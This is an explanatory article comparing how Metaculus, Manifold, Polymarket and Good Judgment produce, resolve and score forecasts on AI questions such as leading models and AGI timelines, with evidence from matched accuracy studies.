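# Choosing among Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Good Judgment for AI forecasts

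## How the four platforms produce a probability

Forecasting platforms are websites where a crowd answers precise questions about the future and the answer is published as a probability. Four of the best known are Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Good Judgment. All four have questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the leading model or how high the top score on a test will go.

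Metaculus and Good Judgment ask people to state probabilities and then combine the answers. Manifold and Polymarket run prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. A share that costs 0.37 therefore implies a probability of about 37%. Every question ends with a resolution, a ruling on the outcome, but who makes it varies by platform.

In February 2026, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) asked which organization's model would lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models with 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. Google was then first, with a score of 38.3%. To compare the platforms, the examples below use invented forecasts for a yes-or-no version of this question: will a Google model rank first on 18 December?

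### Metaculus

A Metaculus forecaster submits a probability with a slider and doesn't buy anything. The site combines the entries into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Because a median is a middle value, one person entering 1% barely shifts it when many others have forecast.

Metaculus illustrates the process with three forecasters, whose numbers fit the Google question well enough. On the first day Alex enters 80% and Bailey 60%, and the site shows 70%. Cedar enters 20% on the second day, and the figure falls to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it falls to 50%, although neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their forecast. Plain medians would give the same figures here, but the weighting matters more when a question has been open for months and has collected stale forecasts. The community prediction can therefore move because the group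 of forecasters has changed, without any news about AI, especially when few people have answered.

Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. The community prediction also excludes bots by default. Until November 2024, when it was deprecated, a separate figure called the "Metaculus Prediction" gave more weight to people with strong track records. Some outdated descriptions of the site, including *Forecasting Platforms*, still describe that weighting.

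For questions about dates or quantities, forecasters draw a probability distribution over the answers. Readers then see the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which are much more informative than a single date for, say, the arrival of human-level AI.

Metaculus scores forecasters with a logarithmic rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the values for the Baseline score, where a forecast of 50% earns zero. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not. On average, forecasters score best by entering the probability they believe. Someone who believes 80% expects about 28 points from entering 80%, about 21 from 90%, and a loss of 34 from 99%. A second measure, the Peer score, compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question.

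Metaculus also uses peer scores to divide the prize money in tournaments. It adds up each person's scores across the questions and squares the total, so a forecaster with 200 points receives four times as much as one with 100. Forecasters with a negative total receive nothing, and the site no longer pays prizes below $50.

Anyone can sign up, and Metaculus charges no entry fee for its competitions. The prizes are modest for most people. Metaculus (2026) lists a $5,000 pool for the Metaculus Cup running from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, and the most accurate forecaster in a policy contest with the research organisation RAND won $927. Metaculus' *Bridgewater Contest* describes a larger contest with the investment firm Bridgewater in early 2026, which offered $30,000 in prizes and possible job opportunities. It says that an earlier round led to several job offers.

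AI forecasters, which are language models set up to give probabilities, compete separately for larger prizes. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026) describes $50,000 tournaments held three times a year, each with 300 to 500 questions. For humans, the more dependable reward is a public record of scores, along with medals and leaderboard rankings. Readers can see the community prediction and the comments behind it for free.

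### Manifold

Manifold users trade in mana, a play currency that they cannot exchange for cash. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes how the markets work. Any user can open a market, choose its opening probability and trade in it, and the same user later resolves it. An automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade, sets the price by formula and moves it with each purchase.

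A simple formula of this type shows why the amount of mana in a market matters so much. Suppose the program starts with 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares on the Google question, which puts the price at 50%, and keeps the product of the two share counts at 10,000.

1. A trader spends 50 mana on YES. The program turns the mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, since one of each always pays exactly 1 between them, and now holds 150 of both.
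2. It hands over YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves about 66.7 YES against 150 NO, so the trader receives about 83.3 YES shares.
3. The new price is the NO stock divided by the total stock, 150 / 216.7, or about 69%.

If the program had started with 1,000 shares of each, the same 50 mana would have moved the price only to about 52%. The trader's opinion is the same in both cases, but the markets differ in depth, which a reader cannot see from the percentage alone.

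Many Manifold markets are thin, with so little trading that one person can move the price. Chen and colleagues sampled 6,272 resolved markets about outside events. The median market had 12 traders besides the creator, and together those traders had spent 1,542 mana on shares. A new user starts with about 1,000 mana, according to Legal Sports Report's *Manifold Markets Review*, which is about two-thirds of that total. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, and moved them more in markets with fewer traders.

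This applies to AI questions too. At one point in January 2026, Manifold's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* had OpenAI at 51%, Google at 21% and Anthropic at 13%, based on a few hundred mana. Traders can reduce these swings by posting limit orders, which wait at a stated price until someone else's trade reaches them.

Successful traders gain mana and standing on the site, and can donate mana to approved charities. Standard use requires no identity check. Prices are public and anyone can download the full record of orders, which makes Manifold unusually convenient for research.

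A large balance is only a rough sign of skill, though, because users can also buy mana, collect it as a bonus for daily activity, and borrow it. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced loans of up to 100% of a user's net worth, charged at 0.03% a day. Users commenting on the change soon found that the loans required a paid membership. Borrowing is attractive because a bet on a distant event otherwise ties up mana until the market resolves. Manifold also briefly paid interest on open positions, but stopped after users created fake markets to collect it.

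Manifold also offered real money for a time. Alongside mana it issued "sweepcash", which winners could redeem for dollars, with a minimum withdrawal of $25 according to an old copy of Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*. The scheme wound down in early 2025, when users commenting on Manifold noted that the site had stopped issuing sweepcash but that markets closing by 3 March would still run their course. In a letter to investors, Manifold's chief executive attributed the return to play money to weak usage and a confusing product, and added that looser US regulation had favoured established rivals. The company now hopes to make money from recruitment and sponsored tournaments, and to become the leading platform for AI forecasting.

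### Polymarket

Polymarket is a real-money market with no program that sets the price. Buyers and sellers post offers in an order book, and a trade happens when two offers match. Suppose the best offer to buy a YES share on the Google question is $0.34 and the best offer to sell one is $0.40. Polymarket displays the midpoint, $0.37, as a probability of 37%. Traders may not get that price, because buying immediately costs $0.40 and selling immediately brings in $0.34. If the gap between the two offers exceeds $0.10, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old.

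A new market has no price until one person's offer for YES and another's offer for NO add up to $1. For example, if one person offers $0.60 for YES and another offers $0.40 for NO, the system creates one share of each and gives them to the two buyers. The first price of YES is then $0.60, which is read as a 60% probability.

A forecaster's reward is profit. A trader who buys 100 YES shares at 40 cents pays $40 and, before fees, either makes $60 or loses $40. If she thinks the true chance is 50%, she expects to make $10. If she thinks it is 38%, she expects to lose money whether she buys at 40 cents or sells at 34, so her opinion doesn't affect the price unless she posts her own offer between the two. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* makes the general point that prices reflect less information when trading costs more. It is therefore worth checking the gap between the buying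 and selling prices and the size of the waiting orders, both free to view, before quoting a Polymarket number.

Polymarket is harder to take part in than the other platforms because traders need funds in USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar, and access depends on where they live. It began without any regulator's approval. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Trump administration had, some months earlier, cleared the way for Polymarket to open a US-based exchange. Prospective traders should check the fees and the current rules for their country before sending money.

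### Good Judgment

The name Good Judgment covers two quite different products. Good Judgment Inc. grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose forecasters did very well in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

Its public site, Good Judgment Open, works much like Metaculus for forecasters, who register, enter probabilities and revise them. Anyone can read the site's crowd forecast without an account. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the number of users above 100,000, but that total doesn't show how many have answered any particular question. Just after the February question on Humanity's Last Exam opened, the site gave each of its six possible answers 16.67%. This was a placeholder, 100% divided by six, but a careless reader could have quoted it as the crowd's estimate of Google's chances.

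A companion question, Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), no longer showed its placeholder in a similarly early snapshot. It showed 45% for a top score between 55% and 65%, and 0% for 75% or more. Very few forecasters seem to have contributed, given the 0% on an outcome ten months away.

The paid product uses forecasts from Superforecasters, the company's registered trademark for people it has selected for their record of high accuracy. A proprietary algorithm combines the probabilities from these professional forecasters, and subscribers see the results, updated daily, on a dashboard named FutureFirst. Good Judgment's *FutureFirst™ signals what's likely to happen in the future* adds that subscribers receive written commentary and can request forecasts on their own questions. The commentary is a large part of what they pay for. Outsiders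 cannot inspect the algorithm, so buyers have to judge the service by its results.

Users of Good Judgment's open site can track their accuracy against the crowd's, and the best may be invited to join the professionals. Good Judgment looks for candidates each autumn, according to a company page that traders quote in a Manifold market, *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*. The chance of an invitation is the site's main attraction for someone who wants paid forecasting work.

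### Measuring the result: Brier score and calibration

The usual measure for comparing platforms is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

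An older version of the formula adds the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every score. In *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, Honner (2023) uses it to score a 70% forecast of rain on a dry day and gets 0.98, where the single-answer version gives 0.49. Two published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. On a well-calibrated platform, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that Manifold markets about outside events resolved YES 0.9 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, while markets in which users asked about their own goals ("Will I finish my thesis?") did so 4.4 points less often. These are averages, so overpricing at one end of the scale can cancel underpricing at the other. A fuller check of calibration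 compares prices and outcomes within each price range.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 60 of 200 questions resolve YES, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A second forecaster says 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 resolve YES, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 resolve YES. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.09 because she distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

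Brier scores have a flaw of their own: they depend heavily on how hard the questions are. If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term depends only on the question, so better estimates of q don't reduce it. It is 0.0196 for an event with a 2% chance and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance. The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals q.

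Now give two perfectly calibrated platforms 100 questions each, and let every forecast equal the true chance.

| | Questions at 2% | Questions at 50% | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 90 | 10 | (90 × 0.0196 + 10 × 0.25) / 100 ≈ 0.043 |
| Platform B | 10 | 90 | (10 × 0.0196 + 90 × 0.25) / 100 ≈ 0.227 |

Platform A appears five times as accurate because its forecasters answered easier questions, not because they made better use of the available information. A site that lists dozens of long shots ("Will this small laboratory have the top model by Friday?") will get an excellent average score almost automatically, while a site that asks mainly about close races will look barely better than flipping a coin.

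Scores can be compared fairly when they cover the same questions. Metaculus reports that, on questions resolved in 2021, its retired track-record aggregate scored 0.107 and the community prediction scored 0.108. This suggests that readers lost very little when the site dropped the more elaborate aggregate. A fair comparison between platforms also requires matched questions, with the same resolution criteria on both sites, scored over the same dates.

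## Checking what an AI question asks and who settles it

The same AI question rarely appears on more than one platform, because each platform covers different parts of the subject and words its questions differently. Anyone choosing a platform should first search all four for their question, then read the resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding the outcome) and find out who will apply them. This often narrows the choice to one platform.

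### Finding a question, or getting one asked

Metaculus is the natural place to start for long-range questions. It has questions on the arrival of human-level AI and on the highest score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test built from visual puzzles. In mid-2026 the ARC-AGI-2 question had 755 forecasters and a median forecast of 96.5%. More speculative questions draw far fewer people, and only 18 had answered one about world GDP per person five years after human-level AI.

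Polymarket concentrates on commercial competition, such as which company will top a ranking at the end of the month. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a trading volume of $319,365 and put the chance of a figure between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion at 65.5%. Manifold's questions are the most varied, because its users write them, and also the most loosely worded. Good Judgment Open has a smaller set of questions written by its staff, including the two on Humanity's Last Exam.

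If nobody has asked the question, the platforms differ a lot in how easy it is to add.

| Platform | How to get a question asked | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Draft it on the site and wait for moderators to review it; organisations can also commission a tournament | Free for a public question, but the drafting takes care; commissioned work costs money |
| Manifold | Write it and open it immediately | Some mana, plus the job of resolving it later |
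| Polymarket | Suggest it to the company, which decides what to list | Free, with no assurance that it will appear |
| Good Judgment | Suggest it to the open site's staff, or pay for professional forecasts | Free to suggest; expensive to commission |

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He thinks the free options cover few topics and have resolution criteria that confuse their users. He prefers an AI forecaster, which will answer a custom question immediately.

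Founders of Manifold started MNX, an exchange for AI-related trading, in 2026. Its planned markets include benchmark results (using data from the research group Epoch AI), the rental price of AI chips, and the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. MNX opened with a trial version and lets traders borrow to enlarge their bets, so it suits people hedging a business risk better than someone who just wants a probability.

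### Who rules on the outcome

**Metaculus** staff compare the evidence with the question's criteria and post the outcome. If the facts are unclear or the question is flawed, they can annul it, and nobody gains or loses points. Forecasters who disagree with a ruling argue against it in the comments, and staff can reverse it.

The typical problem on Metaculus is that long-running questions outlive the tests they name. Its 2020 question on "weakly general" AI refers to the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition that no longer runs. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had met three of the question's four criteria, including a Turing test equivalent to the Loebner one. By his count, only an Atari game remained. But he credited a different model with meeting each of the three criteria, while the question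 requires a single system that can meet all four, and Metaculus kept the question open.

On **Manifold**, creators can trade in the markets they resolve, which creates a risk of dishonest rulings. Vague wording can cause just as much trouble. Moderators can step in when a creator disappears or resolves a market in an obviously wrong way.

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* attracted 316 traders but defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely, as the ability to "understand, learn, and apply its intelligence" much as a human does. The creator then deleted their account, and a moderator had to choose between a demanding Turing test and a "drop-in remote worker" standard. The moderator, who disclosed heavy bets on NO, leaned towards the Turing test because they expected it to be easier to satisfy and wanted to avoid appearing biased. But many traders seemed to have bet NO on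 the assumption that no Turing test would count. One trader was happy to wait until AGI was obvious to ordinary people.

Naming a judge in advance reduces uncertainty about how a question will be settled but doesn't remove it. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* left the ruling to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Traders still had to guess whether they would accept a new model's result on an old competition.

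**Polymarket.** Most rulings go through UMA, an outside "oracle" that reports real-world outcomes to blockchain markets. It works by challenge:

1. A proposer submits an answer and puts up a bond, usually $750. Since August 2025 only accounts on an approved list can propose.
2. For about two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by putting up a matching bond. If nobody does, the answer stands and the winning shares pay out.
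3. After a first challenge, the system discards the answer and requests a new one.
4. A second challenge sends the question to holders of UMA's token, who debate and vote over several days. Each person's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have committed.

This is quick when the answer is obvious, but when it isn't, the voters may have money in the market they are judging. In the best-known dispute, in March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April resolved YES although the two countries had signed nothing. The market had about $7 million in trading, and critics pointed to one large token holder who had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against users' expectations but refused refunds.

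**Good Judgment** staff write the question, name the source that will decide it, answer requests for clarification and post the result. The weakness is that the result depends on that source, so if a leaderboard is slow to list a new model, the official answer can differ from what people in the field already know. Well-documented disputes over AI questions are harder to find here than on Manifold, perhaps because the open site has no money at stake and its staff word questions narrowly.

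### "Best AI model" markets and the Arena leaderboard

Polymarket's regular markets on the "best AI model" pay according to Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into scores and ranks the models, so the markets do not measure capability directly.

The rules matter most when the race is close. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* uses alphabetical order as the final tie-break, so Google would beat xAI on an exact tie. If Arena is offline at the deadline, resolution is delayed until it returns. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* lists a similar market for the end of 2025 that specified the ranking with "style control" on. That setting adjusts the scores for features such as answer length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more correct.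 Two markets resolving on the same day could therefore pay out on different companies if only one used the adjusted ranking.

The choice of leaderboard can make an even bigger difference. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having October's best model, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%. Kalshi, a US exchange that competes with Polymarket, uses LiveBench for its market on the best coding model at the end of 2026. LiveBench scores models on set tasks, which it regularly rewrites so that models cannot memorise the answers. According to *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026), Anthropic led that leaderboard in August with 85.99, OpenAI had four of the top six places and Google's best model was sixteenth. Google's 70% on Polymarket would therefore have been little help to someone choosing a coding assistant.

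All nine contracts in the Kalshi market pay zero if a company without a contract comes first. An eight-member panel put the chance of that at 9.5%. If the panel is right, fair prices for the nine would add up to about 90 cents instead of a dollar, and a reader who scales them up to 100% would overstate the chances of every company listed.

Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, reviewed markets on Polymarket and Kalshi for Asterisk (2026). He found dozens that tracked AI, with $25 million in trading on which laboratories would have the top models on certain dates, compared with $3.8 billion in markets on risks such as wars and bank failures. He could not imagine the AI markets helping a person choose a model, a firm choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation. He argued that Kalshi's weekly contests end too soon to inform any decision and that AI experts do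 not regard Arena's votes as a credible measure of quality.

Schwarz now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the failings of markets. His criticism of the time frame is still hard to answer. His criticism of Arena is slightly too broad, because investors and rival laboratories have good reason to forecast a model's popularity with users. These markets are useful for that purpose, as long as readers don't take "best" to mean "most capable".

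### Metaculus's AGI questions

Journalists often quote Metaculus for the date of AGI, but the site has two questions with quite different criteria. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2020) wrote the one on "weakly general" AI. A single system must:

- pass a Turing test of the Loebner type, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
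- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after seeing very few such exams in training;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of its first level within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher bar. One system must:

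- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of AGI based on work: systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Metaculus's general question is stricter in one respect, because it requires robotic skills. An AI could do remote office jobs long before it had those skills, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out. The question is also looser, because every task is short. A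 system could meet all four criteria and still lack the independence to replace human workers, as Longterm Wiki also notes.

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

In the latest figures available, from between July and October 2026, both questions were still open:

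| Metaculus question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

The medians are not very stable. The median for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 that October, and it is now back in 2030. For weakly general AI, it was 11 December 2026 two years ago, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and has since moved about nine months later. Anyone quoting one of these dates should give the range, the day they read it and the name of the question.

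### Why two platforms show different prices

Prices can differ even between markets on the same event. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched more than 100,000 events on ten prediction markets between 2018 and 2025. Only about 6% appeared on more than one platform at the same time. Equivalent markets differed in price by 2–4% on average after allowing for trading costs.

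In theory, traders should remove such gaps. If YES costs 60 cents on one platform and NO costs 36 cents on another, buying both costs 96 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. But the trader has to leave the money on both platforms until the event resolves. The return is about 4%, which is attractive over a week but not over a year. A small gap on a distant AI question therefore needn't mean that the two crowds disagree.

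The trade is also safe only if the two markets' rules match. Gebele and Matthes note that for New York's highest temperature, Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The same problem could arise with the Arena ranking. Suppose a trader buys YES on Google in a market that uses the ranking with style control on, and NO on Google in a market that uses it with style control off. If Google leads only with style control off, both bets lose.

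When two sites' forecasts differ widely, it is worth comparing the source of the answer, the exact deadline and the rules for unusual cases before deciding which crowd is wiser. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cites the Metaculus question but adds that industry experts must agree, so it is only partly about the event that Metaculus was forecasting. One trader bet NO because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, while another refused to bet because they considered the experts biased.

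Two platforms can use the same criteria but display different statistics. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria, but in late 2025 it showed 2036, about three years later than Metaculus. Manifold displays an expected date (an average), while Metaculus displays a median. If three equally likely dates are 2028, 2033 and 2050, the median is 2033 and the average is 2037. Manifold's market also had only 23 traders, so the gap is weak evidence that forecasters on the two platforms disagree.

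### Traders with inside information

AI companies know their own launch dates and test results before anyone else, and some of their staff trade. According to a February 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 before OpenAI launched its web browser, although the timing alone doesn't show who owned them.

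A Google engineer faces criminal charges over Polymarket bets that involved search data, not an AI product. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the engineer risked about $2.75 million in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The alleged bets included long shots for Google's list of most-searched people, according to Reuters' *US charges Google engineer with insider trading on Polymarket* (2026).

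Gizmodo notes that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders because their bets carry information. Suppose a market gives a 10% chance that a laboratory will release a new model this week, and an engineer who knows the launch date buys until the price reaches 60%. Everyone who reads the price now has a better forecast. But the people who sold to her at 10 cents lose 90 cents a share, and they had no way of knowing what she knew. If this happens often, other traders will demand better prices or leave, which makes the market worse for everyone.

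Insiders' trades may also come too late to help some readers. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that 52% of large long-shot bets on military events won, compared with 14% across all markets, and that successful ones surged in the last twelve hours. According to the study, insider risk is highest for decisions that small groups make inside institutions. A model launch is that kind of decision. A journalist writing tonight may gain from an insider's trade, but a company planning next year's budget probably won't. An outsider has little reason to bet on a launch date.

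## What matched comparisons show about accuracy and money

When platforms were tested on the same questions, Good Judgment's Superforecasters beat Polymarket in two tests and Metaculus beat Manifold in one. The margins were small, and each time someone who worked for the winner did the scoring. A more independent comparison, which left out Good Judgment, found no overall winner. There is little evidence that real money by itself makes forecasts better. None of these tests focused on AI.

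### Good Judgment against Polymarket

Interest-rate decisions suit a comparison because both sides forecast them regularly and nobody disputes the outcome. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared forecasts for 25 meetings of the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. Each forecast gave probabilities for a rise, a cut and no change that added up to 100%.

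The Superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.135 over 1,756 daily forecasts, compared with 0.159 for Polymarket, and were ahead on 76% of days. Meetings with more forecasts count for more in those averages, so Karvetski also weighted each meeting equally, which produced scores of 0.102 for the Superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket.

These scores add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gave the right outcome 74% every day, and one wrong outcome the rest, would score 0.135. At 72%, the score would be 0.157. The Superforecasters' lead is therefore equivalent to putting about two more percentage points on the right outcome.

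Both sides answered the same question on the same days, so the test is fair. But 25 meetings is a small sample, and the daily forecasts add little to it because each is usually close to the previous day's. Karvetski is also a data scientist at Good Judgment, and the company already had a record of beating financial markets on interest rates when he chose the subject.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races from the day before the election. The Superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. Those scores assume the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided at the time. If the Republican won, they would be 0.108 and 0.130.

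The Iowa race alone accounts for about two-fifths of that gap. The Superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. If he had lost, the overall gap would have been about 0.004 instead of 0.015.

The timing probably helped Polymarket, because the Superforecasters were compared with it when the market was at its strongest. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of the same elections, which found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign and pulled ahead near election day, when the polls had become stale.

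Both tests used Good Judgment's paid professionals. Neither is evidence about the free crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open.

### Metaculus, Manifold and Brier.fyi

Some years ago a bot copied questions from Metaculus to Manifold, and a Metaculus employee later compared the two sites on 64 of the yes-or-no questions. The employee averaged each site's squared error over the time each question was open on both sites. The average was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus was more accurate on 48 of the 64 questions.

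Chance alone probably doesn't explain that gap, but the sample favoured Metaculus. The person who ran the bot picked questions that interested the Metaculus community, many of them about the war in Ukraine. On average, these questions also had far more forecasters on Metaculus, and some of the Manifold markets had gone stale. Still, Manifold traders could have moved their prices to the Metaculus figure at any time and, on average, would have gained mana. They didn't, which suggests that few people were watching those markets.

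Brier.fyi, the successor to a site named Calibration City, offers a broader comparison. Its developer, wasabipesto, explains in *Calibration City* that Brier.fyi links markets on essentially the same question from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, then scores them against each other. Across 931 linked markets, no platform was best on every topic. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, Metaculus did best on science, and Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports.

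Manifold's low ranking annoyed its co-founder Austin Chen, who had donated to the project. Manifold's community fund had also given the project $3,500, so the developer had no obvious reason to be biased against Manifold. The science result is the most relevant one for AI forecasts, but science covers much more than AI.

### Whether real money helps

The usual argument for real money is that people think harder when they can lose it, and that those who know more will bet more. Comparing platforms is a poor way to test this, because they also differ in their users, questions and trading systems. The cleanest test would match many Polymarket markets with identical ones on Manifold. The comparisons on Brier.fyi seem to be the only finished test of this kind. A student planned another with at least 150 pairs and opened a Manifold market on whether Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate.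 Traders gave that a 44% chance.

Hypermind, a play-money market with small cash prizes, published its own comparison with Polymarket and Kalshi, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026). Servan-Schreiber analysed 1,141 Hypermind markets from 2014 to 2026 and took the other platforms' scores from Brier.fyi. Most of Hypermind's markets are about elections, geopolitics and the economy, so he recalculated the other platforms' scores for the same mix of topics. On that basis, Hypermind scored 0.119, Kalshi 0.151 and Polymarket 0.155.

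The questions were not matched, so one platform's election questions may still be harder than another's, even though the adjustment evens out the topics. The Polymarket score also rests on just 259 markets, about 28 of them on science, technology or health. Servan-Schreiber reasonably concludes only that the three are about equally accurate. He has a stake in the answer. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), he writes that he has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years.

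Manifold may not match the real-money markets even if Hypermind does. Hypermind gives everyone the same starting balance and never adds to it, so poor forecasters run out of influence. But Manifold users can buy or borrow more mana.

Controlled experiments give a better idea of what does matter. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, used data from the intelligence-agency tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Some forecasters traded in a play-money market. Others worked in teams and stated probabilities, which the researchers scored and combined, much as Metaculus does. Each method had one large group of ordinary forecasters and one small group of elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. All four groups answered the same 136 questions, and the Brier scores again run from 0 to 2:

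| | Play-money market | Scored forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Elite forecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Choosing elite forecasters improved the score by about 21%. The difference between markets and scored forecasts was small enough to be due to chance. Even two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, beat the combined forecast of the 430 ordinary forecasters. The number of forecasters on a question is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the forecast when their skill differs.

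Some caution is warranted because the researchers did not randomly assign the elite forecasters to the two methods, and because two of the researchers, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, led the Good Judgment Project, whose commercial successor sells elite forecasts.

In another experiment, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,300 people to one of two play-money markets covering the same 147 questions. One used an order book, like Polymarket, and scored 0.245. The other used an automated market maker, like Manifold, and was more accurate, scoring 0.211. The order book did worst early in a question and on questions with few traders, which makes sense because a trader in an empty order book has nobody to trade with. Polymarket's system is therefore at a disadvantage on obscure questions, whether people trade with play money or real money.

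How a site combines forecasts matters too. In an earlier experiment, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, and market prices were more accurate than a simple average of stated probabilities. But team forecasts beat the market once the researchers combined them more cleverly. Their formula favoured recent forecasts and people with good records, then pushed the average p away from 50%:

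p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Setting a = 1.5, the value researchers later used for ordinary teams, turns an average of 70% into 78%. This adjustment helps because each person knows only part of the evidence, so a plain average is too close to 50%.

These experiments all used play money. Scientific American noted after the earlier one that strong real-money incentives for thousands of forecasters might still improve a market. Any improvement may come from rewarding a few skilled people. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders produce Polymarket's accuracy, while the majority fund it through their losses. This fits the tournament results, where the forecasters mattered more than the system they used.

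Scored forecasts have an advantage over markets for people who want to prove their own skill. Atanasov and colleagues found that people's rankings correlated more strongly from one season to the next with scored forecasts (0.38) than in markets (0.20). A single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's results for a season.

### Known biases

In a 2026 study in the journal PNAS, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues analyzed about one million forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Tabarrok reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) that calibration was very good overall.

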